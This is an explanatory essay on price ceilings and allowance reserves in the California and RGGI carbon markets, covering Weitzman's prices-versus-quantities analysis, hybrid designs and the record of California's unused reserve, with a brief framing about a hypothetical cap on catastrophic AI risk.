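# Price ceilings and cost containment reserves in California and RGGI cap-and-trade, and what they imply for a cap on catastrophic AI risk

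## How cap-and-trade works and how its prices are limited

In a cap-and-trade system, a regulator fixes the total pollution that a group of firms may emit, issues permits for that amount and lets the firms trade them. Each permit, called an allowance, authorises the emission of one ton of carbon dioxide. California has run such a market since 2013, and the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a group of eastern states, has run one since 2009. Both also have a safety valve, a rule that supplies more allowances when their price reaches a set level. This raises the question of what the cap still limits if the regulator sells more allowances whenever they become expensive.

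A regulator who capped the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI and then sold developers extra permits at a set price would face the same question. Such a scheme is hypothetical, so anyone judging it has to draw inferences from existing markets. Detailed records are available for the California and RGGI carbon markets.

### A market with two firms

A firm that owns an allowance can use it to cover a ton of its own emissions or sell it to an emitter that can put it to better use, and this choice drives these markets (Potomac Economics, 2025, *Annual Report on the Market for RGGI CO2 Allowances*).

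In an invented example, two power companies, Ash and Birch, each emit 60 tons a year. Each can cut up to 30 tons a year, Ash at $10 a ton and Birch at $40. The regulator sets a base cap of 100 tons, so it plans to issue 100 allowances for the year before any price-triggered release, and it auctions all of them. The firms submit sealed bids, and every winner pays the same clearing price. Above $10, Ash would rather cut than buy, so the auction clears at $10. Birch buys 60 allowances. Ash buys 40 and cuts 20 tons, which costs $200. If the regulator had instead ordered each firm to cut 10 tons, the same total reduction would have cost $500.

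After the auction, each firm has until a deadline to surrender one allowance for every ton it emitted. Both American programmes spread this duty over a three-year compliance period. After each of the first two years, RGGI plants must hold allowances for half of their emissions, while California firms surrender allowances for 30% of theirs and settle the rest at the end of the period. A California firm that misses the deadline owes the missing allowances plus three more for each, according to the California profile in the *USA* pages of the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), a forum of governments with carbon markets.

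Firms may also keep allowances for later years, which is called banking. If Ash cuts 30 tons in the first year instead of 20, it has 10 allowances left over, and the two firms together may emit 110 tons in the second year. A cap of 100 tons a year therefore limits the running total of emissions, but emissions in a single year can exceed 100 tons.

Offsets loosen the limit in a different way, by letting a firm surrender credits for reductions made outside the capped sectors, such as by a forest project, in place of allowances. Capped firms can then emit more than the number of allowances permits, and the extra emissions are balanced only if the forest really stored the carbon it was credited for. California lets firms cover up to 6% of their emissions with offsets from 2026. RGGI's limit is 3.3%, but offsets have hardly mattered there because RGGI has credited only one project, for 53,506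 tons. It will approve no new projects from 2027.

Most programmes also set a price floor, below which the regulator will not sell allowances. Suppose a recession lowers the two firms' emissions to 90 tons without any effort to cut them. Without a floor, the price would drop towards zero. With a floor of $5, the regulator sells 90 allowances and keeps 10. The total depends on whether those 10 are sold later. The RGGI states have committed to removing unsold allowances from circulation. California puts them back up for auction once prices recover, and moves those still unsold after 24 months into its reserves.

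### Why a fixed supply makes prices jump

Now suppose Birch's business grows, so that it would emit 75 tons instead of 60. The two firms would emit 135 tons if they cut nothing, and there are still 100 allowances, so they must cut 35 tons. Ash makes all 30 of its cheap cuts, and Birch has to make the other 5, at $40 each. An increase in demand of one-eighth has quadrupled the clearing price, from $10 to $40.

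The price jumps because the number of allowances does not respond to it. In most markets a higher price brings in more supply, which limits the rise. Here the price has to climb to the cost of the next available emissions cut, however high that is. A real market has hundreds of plants with many different costs, and a stock of banked allowances, so its price jumps are smaller than in the example.

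Something like this happened in RGGI in 2024. Its states sold that year's entire reserve in the March auction, which cleared at about $16. By September, the clearing price was $25.75, according to RGGI's market monitor, Potomac Economics (2025). Implied volatility, a measure of the price swings that traders expect, rose from about 25% in the first quarter to 57% in the fourth. The monitor linked the increase to the empty reserve, since no extra supply could reach the three remaining auctions. One year is limited evidence, though. Virginia had just left the market, and the price fell to about $20 in December with the reserve still empty, so changing expectations must have affected it too. Regulators limit prices partly because of such jumps and partly to protect people who pay for electricity and fuel.

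### The two programmes

California's programme covers about 76% of the state's emissions according to ICAP, or about 80% according to the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs it. It began with large industrial plants and electricity, including imported power, and added suppliers of petrol, diesel and natural gas in 2015. Industrial facilities come under the cap once they emit 25,000 tons a year. Drivers and households hold no allowances, but they pay for the programme through fuel prices. Québec linked its programme to California's in January 2014, and the two now hold joint auctions and accept each other's allowances. In 2025 the legislature extended California's programme to 2045 and renamed it from Cap-and-Trade to Cap-and-Invest, according to CARB's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* (2026).

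The base cap for 2026 is about 254 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that measures greenhouse gases by the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. (This is calculated from ICAP's figures, in which the cap falls by about 13.4 million tons a year to 200.5 million in 2030.) Amendments in force since 1 September 2026 make the later budgets much tighter. The law firm Jones Day counts about 2.1 billion allowances for 2027 to 2045, compared with 3.1 billion under the old rules (*California's Cap-and-Invest Overhaul and the Expansion of North America's Largest Carbon Market*, Mondaq). The joint auction of August 2026 cleared at $32.48, not far above the year's floor of $27.94. The state gives away much of the supply to industrial plants and utilities, though many utilities must then put their allowances up for sale.

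RGGI is narrower, covering only power plants that burn fossil fuels and have a capacity of 25 megawatts or more. RGGI lists eleven participating states, which are the six New England states, New York, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland and Virginia. Each state runs its own programme under a shared model rule, and allowances issued by one state are valid in all the others. The states sell allowances at quarterly auctions, which have supplied 94% of all allowances put into circulation so far. The 2026 cap is 90,012,784 short tons (a short ton is 2,000 pounds, about a tenth less than a metric ton). This includes 11.48 million allowances for Virginia, which rejoined for the second half of the year (RGGI 2026). The cap for the other ten states will be 69.8 million short tons in 2027 and will fall to about 9 million by 2037.

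### Three ways to release more allowances

Regulators who want to limit the price have to decide where the extra allowances come from and whether the supply can run out.

One way to limit prices is a reserve, a limited stock of allowances that the regulator sells only at or above a trigger price. The regulator fills an inside-cap reserve by holding back allowances already counted in the base cap. California uses this kind of reserve, and CARB's *Cost Containment Information* describes setting aside "a certain number of allowances from the cap" each year. Selling from the reserve puts those allowances back on the market. If the price never reaches the trigger, they stay unused and emissions end up below the base cap.

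RGGI has an outside-cap reserve, whose allowances the states create in addition to the base cap. In 2026 the reserve equals 10% of the cap. From 2027 the ten states that conducted the latest programme review will have two such reserves, each of about 11.75 million allowances a year, with the second available at a higher price. Selling the reserves would raise the long-run limit substantially. Under the base cap alone, the 2037 limit would be about 89% below the 2025 cap (calculated). RGGI puts the reduction at 74% if the states sell the whole first reserve every year, and at 60% if they sell both.

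A price ceiling goes further, because the regulator sells as many permits at the ceiling price as firms need to comply. California has a ceiling behind its reserve. CARB may hold a ceiling sale only when the reserve is empty and at least one firm lacks enough allowances for that year's deadline. A firm can buy no more than it owes, so nobody can stockpile at that price. Once the allowances set aside for these sales run out, CARB creates price ceiling units, which firms can surrender like allowances. It must spend the revenue from those units on emission reductions elsewhere, at least one ton for each unit sold. The ceiling is roughly three times the August auction price, and California has never come close to using it.

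### An accounting rule

To compare these designs, it helps to add up every permit that could lawfully cover a ton. Over any run of years, if firms comply,

E ≤ C + B + O + R + U

where E is the total emitted by the covered firms, C the sum of the base caps, B the opening bank, O the offsets, R the allowances released from an outside-cap reserve and U the price ceiling units. Releases from an inside-cap reserve have no term of their own, since C already contains them. If the regulator spends its ceiling revenue on reductions elsewhere, those reductions, Q, come off the total, and the limit on net emissions is C + B + O + R + U − Q. Only real reductions belong in Q. (Someone who fully trusts offsets could subtract them for the same reason. Leaving them in is the cautious choice.)

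Suppose Ash and Birch now have a three-year compliance period, with base caps totaling 300 allowances. The firms start with 20 more in the bank and can use 10 offset credits, so they have 330 permits before any extra release. Because business is booming, Birch would emit 100 tons a year without cuts, while Ash would still emit 60. The regulator supplies more allowances at $25. At that price, Ash makes all of its cuts, which total 90 tons over the three years, and Birch makes none, so together they want to emit 390 tons.

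| Design | Base caps | Bank and offsets | Supply beyond the cap | Total emissions | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside-cap reserve of 15 | 300 | 30 | 0 | 330 | $40 |
| Outside-cap reserve of 30 | 300 | 30 | 30 | 360 | $40 |
| Price ceiling | 300 | 30 | 60 | 390 | $25 |

Both reserves sell out, the price keeps rising to $40, and Birch has to cut the remaining tons itself. Under the ceiling, the price stays at $25 and Birch cuts nothing. If Birch grew by another 10 tons a year, the first two totals would stay at 330 and 360, but the third would rise to 420. A regulator with a reserve can therefore state the highest possible total in advance, while a regulator with a ceiling knows the highest price but learns the total afterwards.

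The ceiling sale raises $1,500. If that money buys 60 tons of real reductions elsewhere, net emissions are 330 tons, the same as with the inside-cap reserve. If half of those reductions are not real, net emissions are 360 tons. So the environmental result of a ceiling depends on whether the regulator can buy reductions at that price and whether those reductions are real.

RGGI's 2025 figures roughly fit the rule. Potomac Economics reported that plants owed about 43 million allowances for half of that year's emissions, which puts the total at about 86 million short tons. The cap was 66.6 million, after the states had lowered it to absorb old surpluses. Emissions were therefore almost 30% over the cap, which the rules allowed. The states sold 8.1 million allowances from the reserve outside the cap, and the bank of surplus allowances shrank from 62 million to 48 million. The cap, reserve sales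 and bank withdrawals add up to about 89 million, within 3 million of the plants' emissions.

For California, the limit applies only to the joint market with Québec, because California's firms can surrender Québec's allowances. The climate economist Danny Cullenward (2026) puts the opening bank at about 379 million allowances as of December 2024, roughly one and a half times the 2026 base cap, and notes that CARB's budget figures leave them out. Offsets will raise the limit less than they used to, since the 2025 law directs CARB to remove an equal number of allowances from future budgets. The 2026 amendments also set up a pool of up to 118 million allowances for manufacturers that invest in cutting their emissions. The Los Angeles Times' *California extends its key climate program, but critics say it's being weakened* (2026) described this pool as "above the cap". No price triggers it, so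 it fits none of the three designs, but any allowance issued from it permits another ton and must be added to the sum alongside C.

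## When economics favours limiting the price over fixing the quantity

A fixed cap leaves the price uncertain and a price ceiling leaves emissions uncertain, and either kind of uncertainty can be expensive. Weitzman worked out which is worse in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), and economists still start from his answer when they argue about price ceilings.

He compared a simple price, such as a tax on every ton emitted, with a simple limit on quantity. A regulator that knew exactly what emission cuts would cost could reach the same result either way, by choosing the tax that leads firms to the quantity it wants. The policies differ because the regulator has to choose before it knows the costs.

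### A worked comparison

The comparison needs two curves. Marginal abatement cost is the cost of cutting one more ton of emissions, and it rises as firms run out of cheap cuts. Marginal damage is the harm done by one more ton, and it may rise as emissions grow. Suppose the regulator expects both to be $40 at its target. It can cap emissions at the target or charge a tax of $40 a ton. The slope of marginal abatement cost, c, is 2, so each further ton costs $2 more to cut than the one before. The slope of marginal damage is b, so each further ton emitted does b dollars more harm than the last.

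Now suppose every cut turns out to cost $10 more than the regulator expected. Under the cap, firms still meet the target, and the last ton costs them $50 to cut. Under the tax, they stop cutting when the next ton would cost more than $40, so they emit 5 tons more than the target. Those 5 tons would have cost $45 each to cut on average, which makes a saving of $225. (The tax payments move money from firms to the government, so they are not a cost to society as a whole.)

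The saving is worth having only if it exceeds the harm those 5 tons do. If b is 0.5, marginal damage rises only from $40 to $42.50, the extra harm is $206.25, and society is $18.75 better off with the tax. If b is 6, marginal damage rises to $70, the extra harm is $275, and society is $50 worse off with the tax. The result is the same if cuts cost $10 less than expected and the tax leads firms to cut 5 tons more than the target.

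| | b = 0.5 | b = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs $10 higher: abatement cost saved | $225.00 | $225.00 |
| Costs $10 higher: extra harm | $206.25 | $275.00 |
| Costs $10 lower: harm avoided | $193.75 | $125.00 |
| Costs $10 lower: extra abatement cost | $175.00 | $175.00 |
| Advantage of the tax, either way | +$18.75 | −$50.00 |

A regulator who knew that costs were $10 higher would allow 4 extra tons in the first case and 1.25 in the second. The tax allows 5 extra tons in both cases and the cap allows none, so the tax is closer to the right amount in the first case and the cap is closer in the second.

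The same steps give a general formula. Under a tax, a cost surprise of s dollars changes emissions by s/c tons. Measured against the tax rate, the firms' saving is a triangle with an area of s²/2c, and the extra harm is a triangle with an area of bs²/2c². Averaging over all the surprises that might occur replaces s² with σ², the variance of the cost shock. The expected advantage of a price over a quantity is therefore

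σ²/2c − bσ²/2c² = σ²(c − b)/(2c²)

With σ = 10 and c = 2, this gives +18.75 when b = 0.5 and −50 when b = 6, as in the table.

A price is better when marginal abatement cost is steeper than marginal damage. Greater uncertainty about costs makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which option is better. Choosing a price can lead to large losses under a wider range of conditions than it can lead to large gains. If the cost slope c falls to 0.25 while the damage slope b stays at 0.5, a $10 cost surprise moves emissions by 40 tons under a price, and the cap does better by $200. That loss grows without limit as the marginal cost curve flattens or the marginal damage curve steepens. A price yields a very large gain only when both curves are nearly flat and damage is the flatter of the two. Weitzman concluded that a cautious planner who is unsure of the slopes will often prefer a quantity,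 because it is better at avoiding very bad mistakes.

He also found that prices do better when there are many firms with unrelated costs, since a single price leads the firms that can cut cheaply to cut more. But he was comparing a price with a separate quota for each firm. A market in allowances also shifts cuts to those firms, as it did with Ash and Birch, so a price does not have this advantage over cap-and-trade.

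### What the formula assumes

In Weitzman's model, the regulator sets either a price or a quantity and can't change it for some time. Near the target, the marginal cost and marginal damage curves are straight lines. Surprises in cost shift the marginal cost curve up or down by a modest amount without changing its slope, and they are uncorrelated with surprises in damage. Firms know their own costs and minimise them, and no one carries allowances from one year to the next.

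Several of these assumptions are doubtful. Watson and Ridker (1984), in *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty*, questioned the straight lines and the form of the cost surprise. They used curves estimated from data instead, and surprises that scale costs up or down in proportion. Weitzman himself considered a regulator who is unsure of the slope of the cost curve. This uncertainty favours fixing the quantity, because the regulator can no longer predict how strongly firms will respond to a price.

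The formula does not include uncertainty about damage, because firms respond to their own costs and the regulator's rule, and so emit the same amount however harmful the pollution turns out to be. Adar and Griffin (1976), in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, also found that when only the damage is uncertain, taxes, standards and auctioned pollution rights all produce the same expected benefit. Not knowing the damage still leads to bad targets and bad taxes, but it gives no reason to prefer a tax to a quantity limit, or the reverse.

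### Why carbon has a flat damage curve

The harm soot and sulphur dioxide do in a given year depends roughly on how much firms emit that year, whereas the harm from carbon dioxide depends on how much has accumulated in the atmosphere. A single year's carbon dioxide emissions add little to that stock.

Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2002, illustrated the effect with rough numbers. In 1995, the atmosphere held greenhouse gases equivalent to about 760 billion tons of carbon, 170 billion more than before industrialisation. The world was adding around 10 billion tons a year. In his sketch, the harm from one more ton rises from about $1 at the pre-industrial level to a little over $20 at the 1995 level. Stopping all emissions for a year would therefore lower marginal damage by only about a dollar (calculated from his figures).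 The cost of cutting, on the other hand, rises steeply within a single year. (Pizer counts tons of carbon. A ton of carbon makes 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so his prices have to be divided by 3.67 before comparing them with allowance prices.)

He then estimated the slopes for 2010 with a model of the world economy and climate, run for thousands of randomly drawn futures. Marginal abatement cost rose by $5.40 a ton for each extra billion tons cut, while marginal damage changed by about a tenth of a cent. With a variance of 270, Weitzman's formula gives the price an advantage of about $25 billion, or $10 billion after discounting to 1995. In the full simulation, the best tax produced a gain of about $2.5 billion and the best cap $0.3 billion. The formula was therefore right about which policy was better in this model, but it overstated the advantage more than fourfold. One complication is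 that abatement costs cannot fall below zero, and in about half of the simulated futures emissions were below the best cap without any policy.

The assumption that each ton cut prevents about the same harm is most convincing for a single year, because emissions over several decades can change the stock substantially. In *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty* (2008), Murray, Newell and Pizer think it almost certain that the first ton cut from a total covering many decades would prevent more harm than the last. In *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (2003), Newell and Pizer found that prices tend to work better than quantities for long-lived pollutants, but that this advantage shrinks when cost surprises persist from year to year or the pollutant decays slowly, because the extra emissions that a fixed price allows then accumulate. Giving more weight to future harm also strengthens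 the case for quantities.

California's programme is so small that its choice of cap barely moves the world along the damage curve. The 2.1 billion allowances that the state plans to issue for 2027 to 2045 represent less than 0.6 billion tons of carbon, under a tenth of one percent of the 1995 stock (calculated). Judged by the slopes alone, the case for a price should be even stronger in a small carbon market than in a global one.

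### What a damage threshold changes

The argument for a price assumes that damage rises smoothly. Weitzman gave the counterexample of a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. Near that level, a little more pollution does a lot of harm, so the regulator should fix the quantity.

Suppose everybody knew that passing 765 billion tons of carbon in the atmosphere would cause $10 trillion of harm. The marginal damage curve would be almost vertical at that point, and a tax that let carbon pass the threshold because cuts were slightly more expensive than expected would be a terrible policy.

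Now suppose scientists knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 760 and 860 billion tons, with every point equally likely. Each further billion tons would add one percentage point to the chance of disaster, or $100 of expected harm per ton, from the first ton of the year to the last. Pizer notes this smoothing effect in passing. Marginal damage can therefore be very high but flat when the threshold is unknown, in which case a high price is better than a fixed quantity under the formula. This calculation treats a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion as equivalent to losing $100 billion for certain. A regulator who considered the 1% chance worse than the certain loss would want a higher price, and one who later learned roughly where the threshold was would have reason to switch to a cap.

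### When costs and damage rise together

Surprises in cost and damage can also have a common cause. In the case where b is 0.5 and the tax was ahead by $18.75, suppose each ton emitted does $10 more harm when cuts cost $10 more than expected, and $10 less harm when they cost $10 less. When costs are high, the tax still leads firms to emit 5 extra tons, which now do $50 more harm than before. When costs are low, the 5 extra tons that firms cut prevent $50 less harm. The tax goes from $18.75 ahead to $31.25 behind. It would lose its advantage if marginal damage rose by just $3.75 with each $10 rise in cost.

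Weitzman had noted this effect in a footnote. In general, it subtracts the covariance of the two surprises, divided by c, from the price's advantage. Covariance measures how much two quantities move together, and is 100 in the example. When costs and damage move in opposite directions, the covariance is negative, which increases the price's advantage.

Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, argued that economists had treated uncertainty about damage as irrelevant for two decades, and so had neglected its correlation with uncertainty about costs. He found that with plausible numbers, this correlation would reverse a recommendation for a price and favour a quantity instead. He thought the opposite reversal was less likely.

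The correlation that worried Stavins probably holds for carbon. If the world economy grows faster than expected, emissions without any policy are higher, so a given target costs more to reach. The stock of carbon also ends up larger, so each ton does more harm. In Pizer's simulation, the best tax gained about eight times as much as the best cap in a single year but only five times as much over the long run, and Pizer thinks this correlation is why. In his model, the correlation weakens the case for a price but doesn't overturn it. The result might differ in a model with a steeper damage curve.

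Correlation between uncertain abatement costs and damage also means that constant marginal damage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tax to be the best policy, according to Stranlund (2015) in *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies*. Even if every ton emitted in a given year does the same harm, that harm may be greater in boom years. A price that rises with the demand for allowances would then do better than a fixed price.

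### Combining a cap with a price

A cap and a tax are the two extremes of an allowance supply curve, which shows how many allowances the regulator offers at each price. The curve is vertical under a cap and flat under a tax. Murray and colleagues point out that the ideal curve would follow marginal damage, so that firms could emit an extra ton whenever avoiding it would cost more than the harm it would do. Regulators can approximate such a curve by joining vertical and flat pieces.

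Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed a design of this kind in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, combining permits with a fee and a subsidy. A firm pays the fee on each ton it emits beyond what its permits cover, and collects the subsidy on each permit it doesn't use. Nobody would pay more than the fee for a permit or sell one for less than the subsidy, so the fee works as a price ceiling and the subsidy as a floor. Emissions equal the cap only when the price lies between the two.

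In the steep case above, where b is 6, the right fee is $47.50 and the right subsidy is $32.50. If costs are $10 higher than expected, firms pay the fee on 1.25 tons, which is exactly what a fully informed regulator would allow. Society is then $6.25 better off than with the cap alone and $56.25 better off than with the tax. The match is exact only because the example has two possible cost surprises. When costs can take many values, a curve with two steps will match marginal damage at only a few points.

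A hybrid can always copy a pure tax or a pure cap, so the best hybrid should do at least as well as either. For climate policy, Pizer estimated that the best tax would produce a long-run expected gain of $337 billion and the best cap $69 billion. The best hybrid beat the tax by only about $2 billion. When marginal damage is nearly flat, a tax already follows it closely, so a hybrid can add little.

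The hybrid made far more difference when the cap was too strict. Pizer simulated a policy of holding world emissions at their 1990 level from 2010 onwards. Without a price ceiling, the policy had an expected loss of $3,359 billion. With a ceiling of $50 per ton of carbon, or about $14 per ton of carbon dioxide, it had an expected gain of $146 billion.

These amounts depend heavily on the assumed harm from warming, which Pizer put at between nothing and 3.2% of world output for a rise of three degrees. If the true harm is greater, the 1990 target is less excessive and keeping to it costs society less. The ranking of the policies is more reliable than the amounts, since it depends mainly on damage rising smoothly with warming.

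Murray and colleagues replaced the price ceiling with a limited reserve of allowances, like those in California and RGGI. Once the reserve runs out, the supply curve becomes vertical again.

| Design | Shape of the supply curve | If demand keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | Vertical | The price rises and emissions stay the same |
| Tax | Flat | Emissions rise and the price stays the same |
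| Cap with floor and ceiling | Flat, vertical, flat | The price rises to the ceiling, then emissions rise |
| Cap with floor and limited reserve | Flat, vertical, flat, vertical | The price rises to the trigger, emissions rise by the size of the reserve, then the price rises again |

A limited reserve makes sense if damage rises more steeply as emissions grow, because the reserve runs out before emissions reach the steep part. The limit also keeps firms from buying a huge stock of cheap allowances when they expect stricter rules. Murray and colleagues suggested a reserve of perhaps 10 to 20% of the annual cap. The right size depends on the trigger price, because a lower trigger attracts more buyers and so requires a larger reserve.

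In their account, the regulator can fill the reserve by borrowing allowances from future caps, which keeps the long-run total unchanged. Alternatively, it can create new allowances, as RGGI does, but this turns the cap into a range.

### What banking adds to the comparison

Weitzman's original model left out banking. Murray and colleagues argue that banking lets firms under a cap respond to news before the regulator does. If firms learn that the government will tighten the cap in a few years, they cut emissions more now and save their allowances, which raises today's price. Under a tax, a firm that expects a higher rate later has almost no reason to cut more now, because it cannot save the extra cuts. The American market for sulphur dioxide allowances behaved as they describe. The price began to climb in 2004, when the government was debating a cut in the cap that would start in 2010. By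 2008 it had settled at about twice its earlier level.

From this they conclude that a cap with full banking and borrowing could work better than a tax even for carbon, and they see a reserve as a partial substitute for borrowing. The conclusion holds only if firms predict future policy well and can borrow allowances from later years, which regulators rarely permit.

Weitzman (2019) disagreed in *Prices or Quantities Can Dominate Banking and Borrowing*. In his model, firms learn about future costs two periods before the regulator does, and either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always does better than a cap with banking and borrowing. In the model by Murray and colleagues, by contrast, the government eventually learns the true costs and damage and corrects the total, so firms that act early are anticipating the correct total. Banking is therefore an argument for caps only if officials update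 them well.

### A ceiling set at harm or at affordability

Environmental groups have objected that price ceilings sacrifice the environmental target to protect firms from its cost. Murray and colleagues report that seventeen groups opposed a safety valve in an October 1997 letter to President Clinton, warning that it would weaken the incentive to develop clean technology. Some of these groups later compromised and supported a 2008 Senate bill that included a limited reserve.

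Economists argue that the effect of a price ceiling depends on how the regulator chose it. If the ceiling equals marginal damage, a firm will buy an extra permit only when cutting a ton of emissions would cost more than the harm that ton does. Forcing the firm to cut it would make society poorer. Such a ceiling also removes the reward for innovation only for technologies that cost more per ton than the damage they prevent.

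But a ceiling chosen because firms or voters can afford it has no such justification. In the example, suppose costs are $10 higher than expected and the regulator sets the ceiling at $42. Firms buy permits for 4 extra tons, which saves them $184. If b is 0.5, those tons do $164 of harm, marginal damage rises to exactly $42, and no other ceiling would do better. If b is 6, the same 4 tons do $208 of harm, and the last ton does about $64 of damage although firms pay only $42 for it. Society would have been $24 better off with the cap alone. The public can't tell from the price alone which case applies.

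Murray and colleagues accept that politicians may settle for a ceiling that is "not too high", because nobody can measure the benefit of cutting greenhouse gases precisely. This considerably weakens the defence of the ceiling, which relies on an estimate of harm. Officials without such an estimate are likely to set the ceiling by what seems affordable instead.

The reply also assumes that the target was a rough attempt to balance costs against harm. Some people support a cap for other reasons, such as a belief that emissions must not cross some threshold, or that polluters have no right to impose the harm at any price. Showing them that the benefit of the extra tons exceeds the harm does not answer their objection, because they never agreed to judge the cap by that comparison.

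Pizer has a more practical argument for a ceiling. A government facing very high costs would probably abandon a strict target, and firms that expect this have a reason to delay research and keep old plants running so that costs look high. If the government promises to sell permits at a known price, firms gain nothing by inflating costs. Pizer offers no data on whether firms behave this way. His simulation suggests that a ceiling need not be low to reduce losses. With the 1990 target, a ceiling of $100 per ton of carbon had barely a one-in-four chance of being used in 2010, yet it reduced the expected loss from $3,359 billion to $287 billion.

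## California's reserve, filled from inside the cap

California's limited reserve is the Allowance Price Containment Reserve. CARB first offered allowances from it in March 2013, and no firm has bought any. It still holds enough allowances to cover more than 150 million tons of emissions, so it could have a large effect if prices reached the trigger.

### From the annual budget to a tier

Under CARB's *Final Regulation Order*, which contains the 2026 amendments, the reserve took 1% of the annual allowance budgets for 2013 and 2014, 4% for 2015 to 2017 and 7% for 2018 to 2020. The 2020 share was about 23.4 million allowances (calculated). For later years, the rules specify a number of allowances instead of a percentage, falling from 12.8 million in 2021 to 2.3 million in 2030.

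CARB put all ten of those contributions into the reserve in 2021, so it already contains allowances from the budgets for 2027 to 2030. They sit in two tiers, each with its own trigger price. For 2026, CARB's *2026 Annual Allowance Price Containment Reserve Notice* (2025) lists 66.8 million allowances at $65.31 in tier 1 and 89.5 million at $83.92 in tier 2. Together they equal about three-fifths of the year's base cap. The rules make it possible to calculate which budgets they came from:

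| Budget years | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | 40,611,000 | 40,611,000 | 81,222,000 |
| 2021–2030 | 26,200,000 | 48,926,000 | 75,126,000 |
| Stock in August 2026 | 66,811,000 | 89,537,000 | 156,348,000 |
| 2031–2045 (added by the 2026 amendments) | 13,043,000 | 0 | 13,043,000 |
| Stock after the addition | 79,854,000 | 89,537,000 | 169,391,000 |

### How a firm would buy one

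Only firms that must surrender allowances in California, or have volunteered to, may buy from the reserve. Financial traders and Québec's firms may not, although they can bid in the ordinary auctions.

Suppose a California cement maker discovered in August 2026 that it was 15,000 allowances short. CARB's *Reserve Sale Notice* (2026) announced a sale for 30 September. The firm would have had to apply by 10 September and provide a bid guarantee by 18 September. The guarantee can be cash, a letter of credit or a bond, and must cover the full value of the bids. If the firm bid for 10,000 allowances in tier 1 and another 5,000 in tier 2 in case tier 1 sold out, it would have needed a guarantee of $1,072,700. It would then have paid by 12 October and received its allowances on 23 October, shortly before the deadline at the start of November.

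CARB must offer the whole reserve at every sale, starting with tier 1. If firms bid for more than the tier contains, each receives the same share of its bid, according to the California Code of Regulations' *Sale of Allowances from the Allowance Price Containment Reserve*. If tier 1 bids totaled 80 million, the cement maker would get 8,351 of the 10,000 allowances it wanted there. If tier 1 has allowances left over, CARB sells them to the tier 2 bidders at the tier 1 price. So with few other bidders, the firm would pay $65.31 for each of its 15,000 allowances.

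Allowances bought from the reserve go into the account a firm uses to meet its obligations, not the one it trades from, so the reserve is a poor source of allowances for resale. A firm may buy more than it needs for the next deadline, up to the general limit on its holdings. It can also use reserve allowances for emissions from any year, whereas an ordinary allowance cannot cover emissions from before its budget year.

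CARB always offers a sale in September. Before the 2026 amendments, it offered one in any other quarter if the previous quarter's auction had cleared at 60% or more of the tier 1 price. That threshold was $39.19 for 2026. A sale goes ahead only if at least one firm applies and provides a guarantee.

### How the trigger prices rise

Both tier prices go up each year by 5% plus inflation, so 3% inflation means an increase of 8%. CARB has published these prices since the two-tier system began:

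| Year | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $41.40 | $53.20 | – |
| 2022 | $46.05 | $59.17 | 11.2% |
| 2023 | $51.92 | $66.71 | 12.7% |
| 2024 | $56.20 | $72.21 | 8.2% |
| 2025 | $60.47 | $77.70 | 7.6% |
| 2026 | $65.31 | $83.92 | 8.0% |

The high inflation of 2021 and 2022 made the trigger climb quickly, and tier 1 now costs 58% more than it did in 2021.

Until 2020 the reserve had three tiers, with 2013 prices of $40, $45 and $50 that rose by the same formula. Even without inflation, the lowest price would have passed $56 by 2020 (calculated). The change to two tiers therefore lowered the trigger price by at least a quarter.

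The old reserve contained 121.8 million allowances at the end of 2017, according to CARB (2018). CARB spread one-third of them over the reserve's three tiers, where it also put 20.9 million allowances that had gone unsold at ordinary auctions for more than two years. It kept the other two-thirds off the market until 2021, when it moved them into the new tiers. Whatever remained in the old tiers at the end of 2020 went into the account for price ceiling sales. With no sales from the reserve, that was at least 61.5 million allowances (calculated). They are still available, but only at the ceiling price.

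### The sale record

CARB's *Reserve Sale Notices and Reports* lists 32 numbered sales between March 2013 and September 2025. CARB's *Staff Report* (January 2026) stated that firms had not yet needed the reserve to comply. Under the 60% rule, in effect since 2018, CARB had offered five extra sales by August 2024, but none took place. Nobody applied for the sales of December 2023, September 2024 or September 2025 (CARB 2023, 2024, 2025).

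The size of the reserve confirms this for the years since 2021. The contributions for 2021 to 2030 plus two-thirds of the old stock equal 156,348,000 allowances, exactly the number CARB offered in its August 2026 notice. If a firm had bought even one bundle of 1,000, the total would be lower.

Firms had no reason to buy from the reserve, because allowances were much cheaper at auction. The table compares auction prices with the tier 1 price. The 2012 price is from Shea, the 2021 price is from CARB's *California and Quebec release summary results from 26th joint cap-and-trade allowance auction* (2021), and the 2023 and 2024 prices are from the broker Evolution Markets (2023, 2024). Both 2026 prices are from Jones's *California’s latest cap-and-invest auction reflects growing market confidence and progress towards linkage* (2026).

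| Auction | Clearing price | Tier 1 price | Share of tier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | $10.09 | $40.00 (2013) | 25% |
| February 2021 | $17.80 | $41.40 | 43% |
| November 2023 | $38.73 | $51.92 | 75% |
| May 2024 | $37.02 | $56.20 | 66% |
| August 2024 | $30.24 | $56.20 | 54% |
| May 2026 | $28.81 | $65.31 | 44% |
| August 2026 | $32.48 | $65.31 | 50% |

The dates of the reserve sales give a rough idea of prices in the years missing from the table. From 2018 to 2020, CARB offered only the annual sale each autumn, so auctions that could have triggered another sale must have cleared below 60% of tier 1. It offered two extra sales between September 2021 and September 2022, which means that prices reached 60% around the start of 2022. There were no extra sales in 2025. (The spring auction is an exception, since the September sale takes place whatever its result.)

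The gap between the auction price and the tier 1 price has also widened. Between November 2023 and August 2026, the auction price fell by 16% while the tier 1 price rose by 26%. With inflation at 3%, the tier 1 price would be about $89 in 2030. To reach that level by then, the auction price would have to rise by almost 29% a year from August 2026.

### What an unused reserve can show

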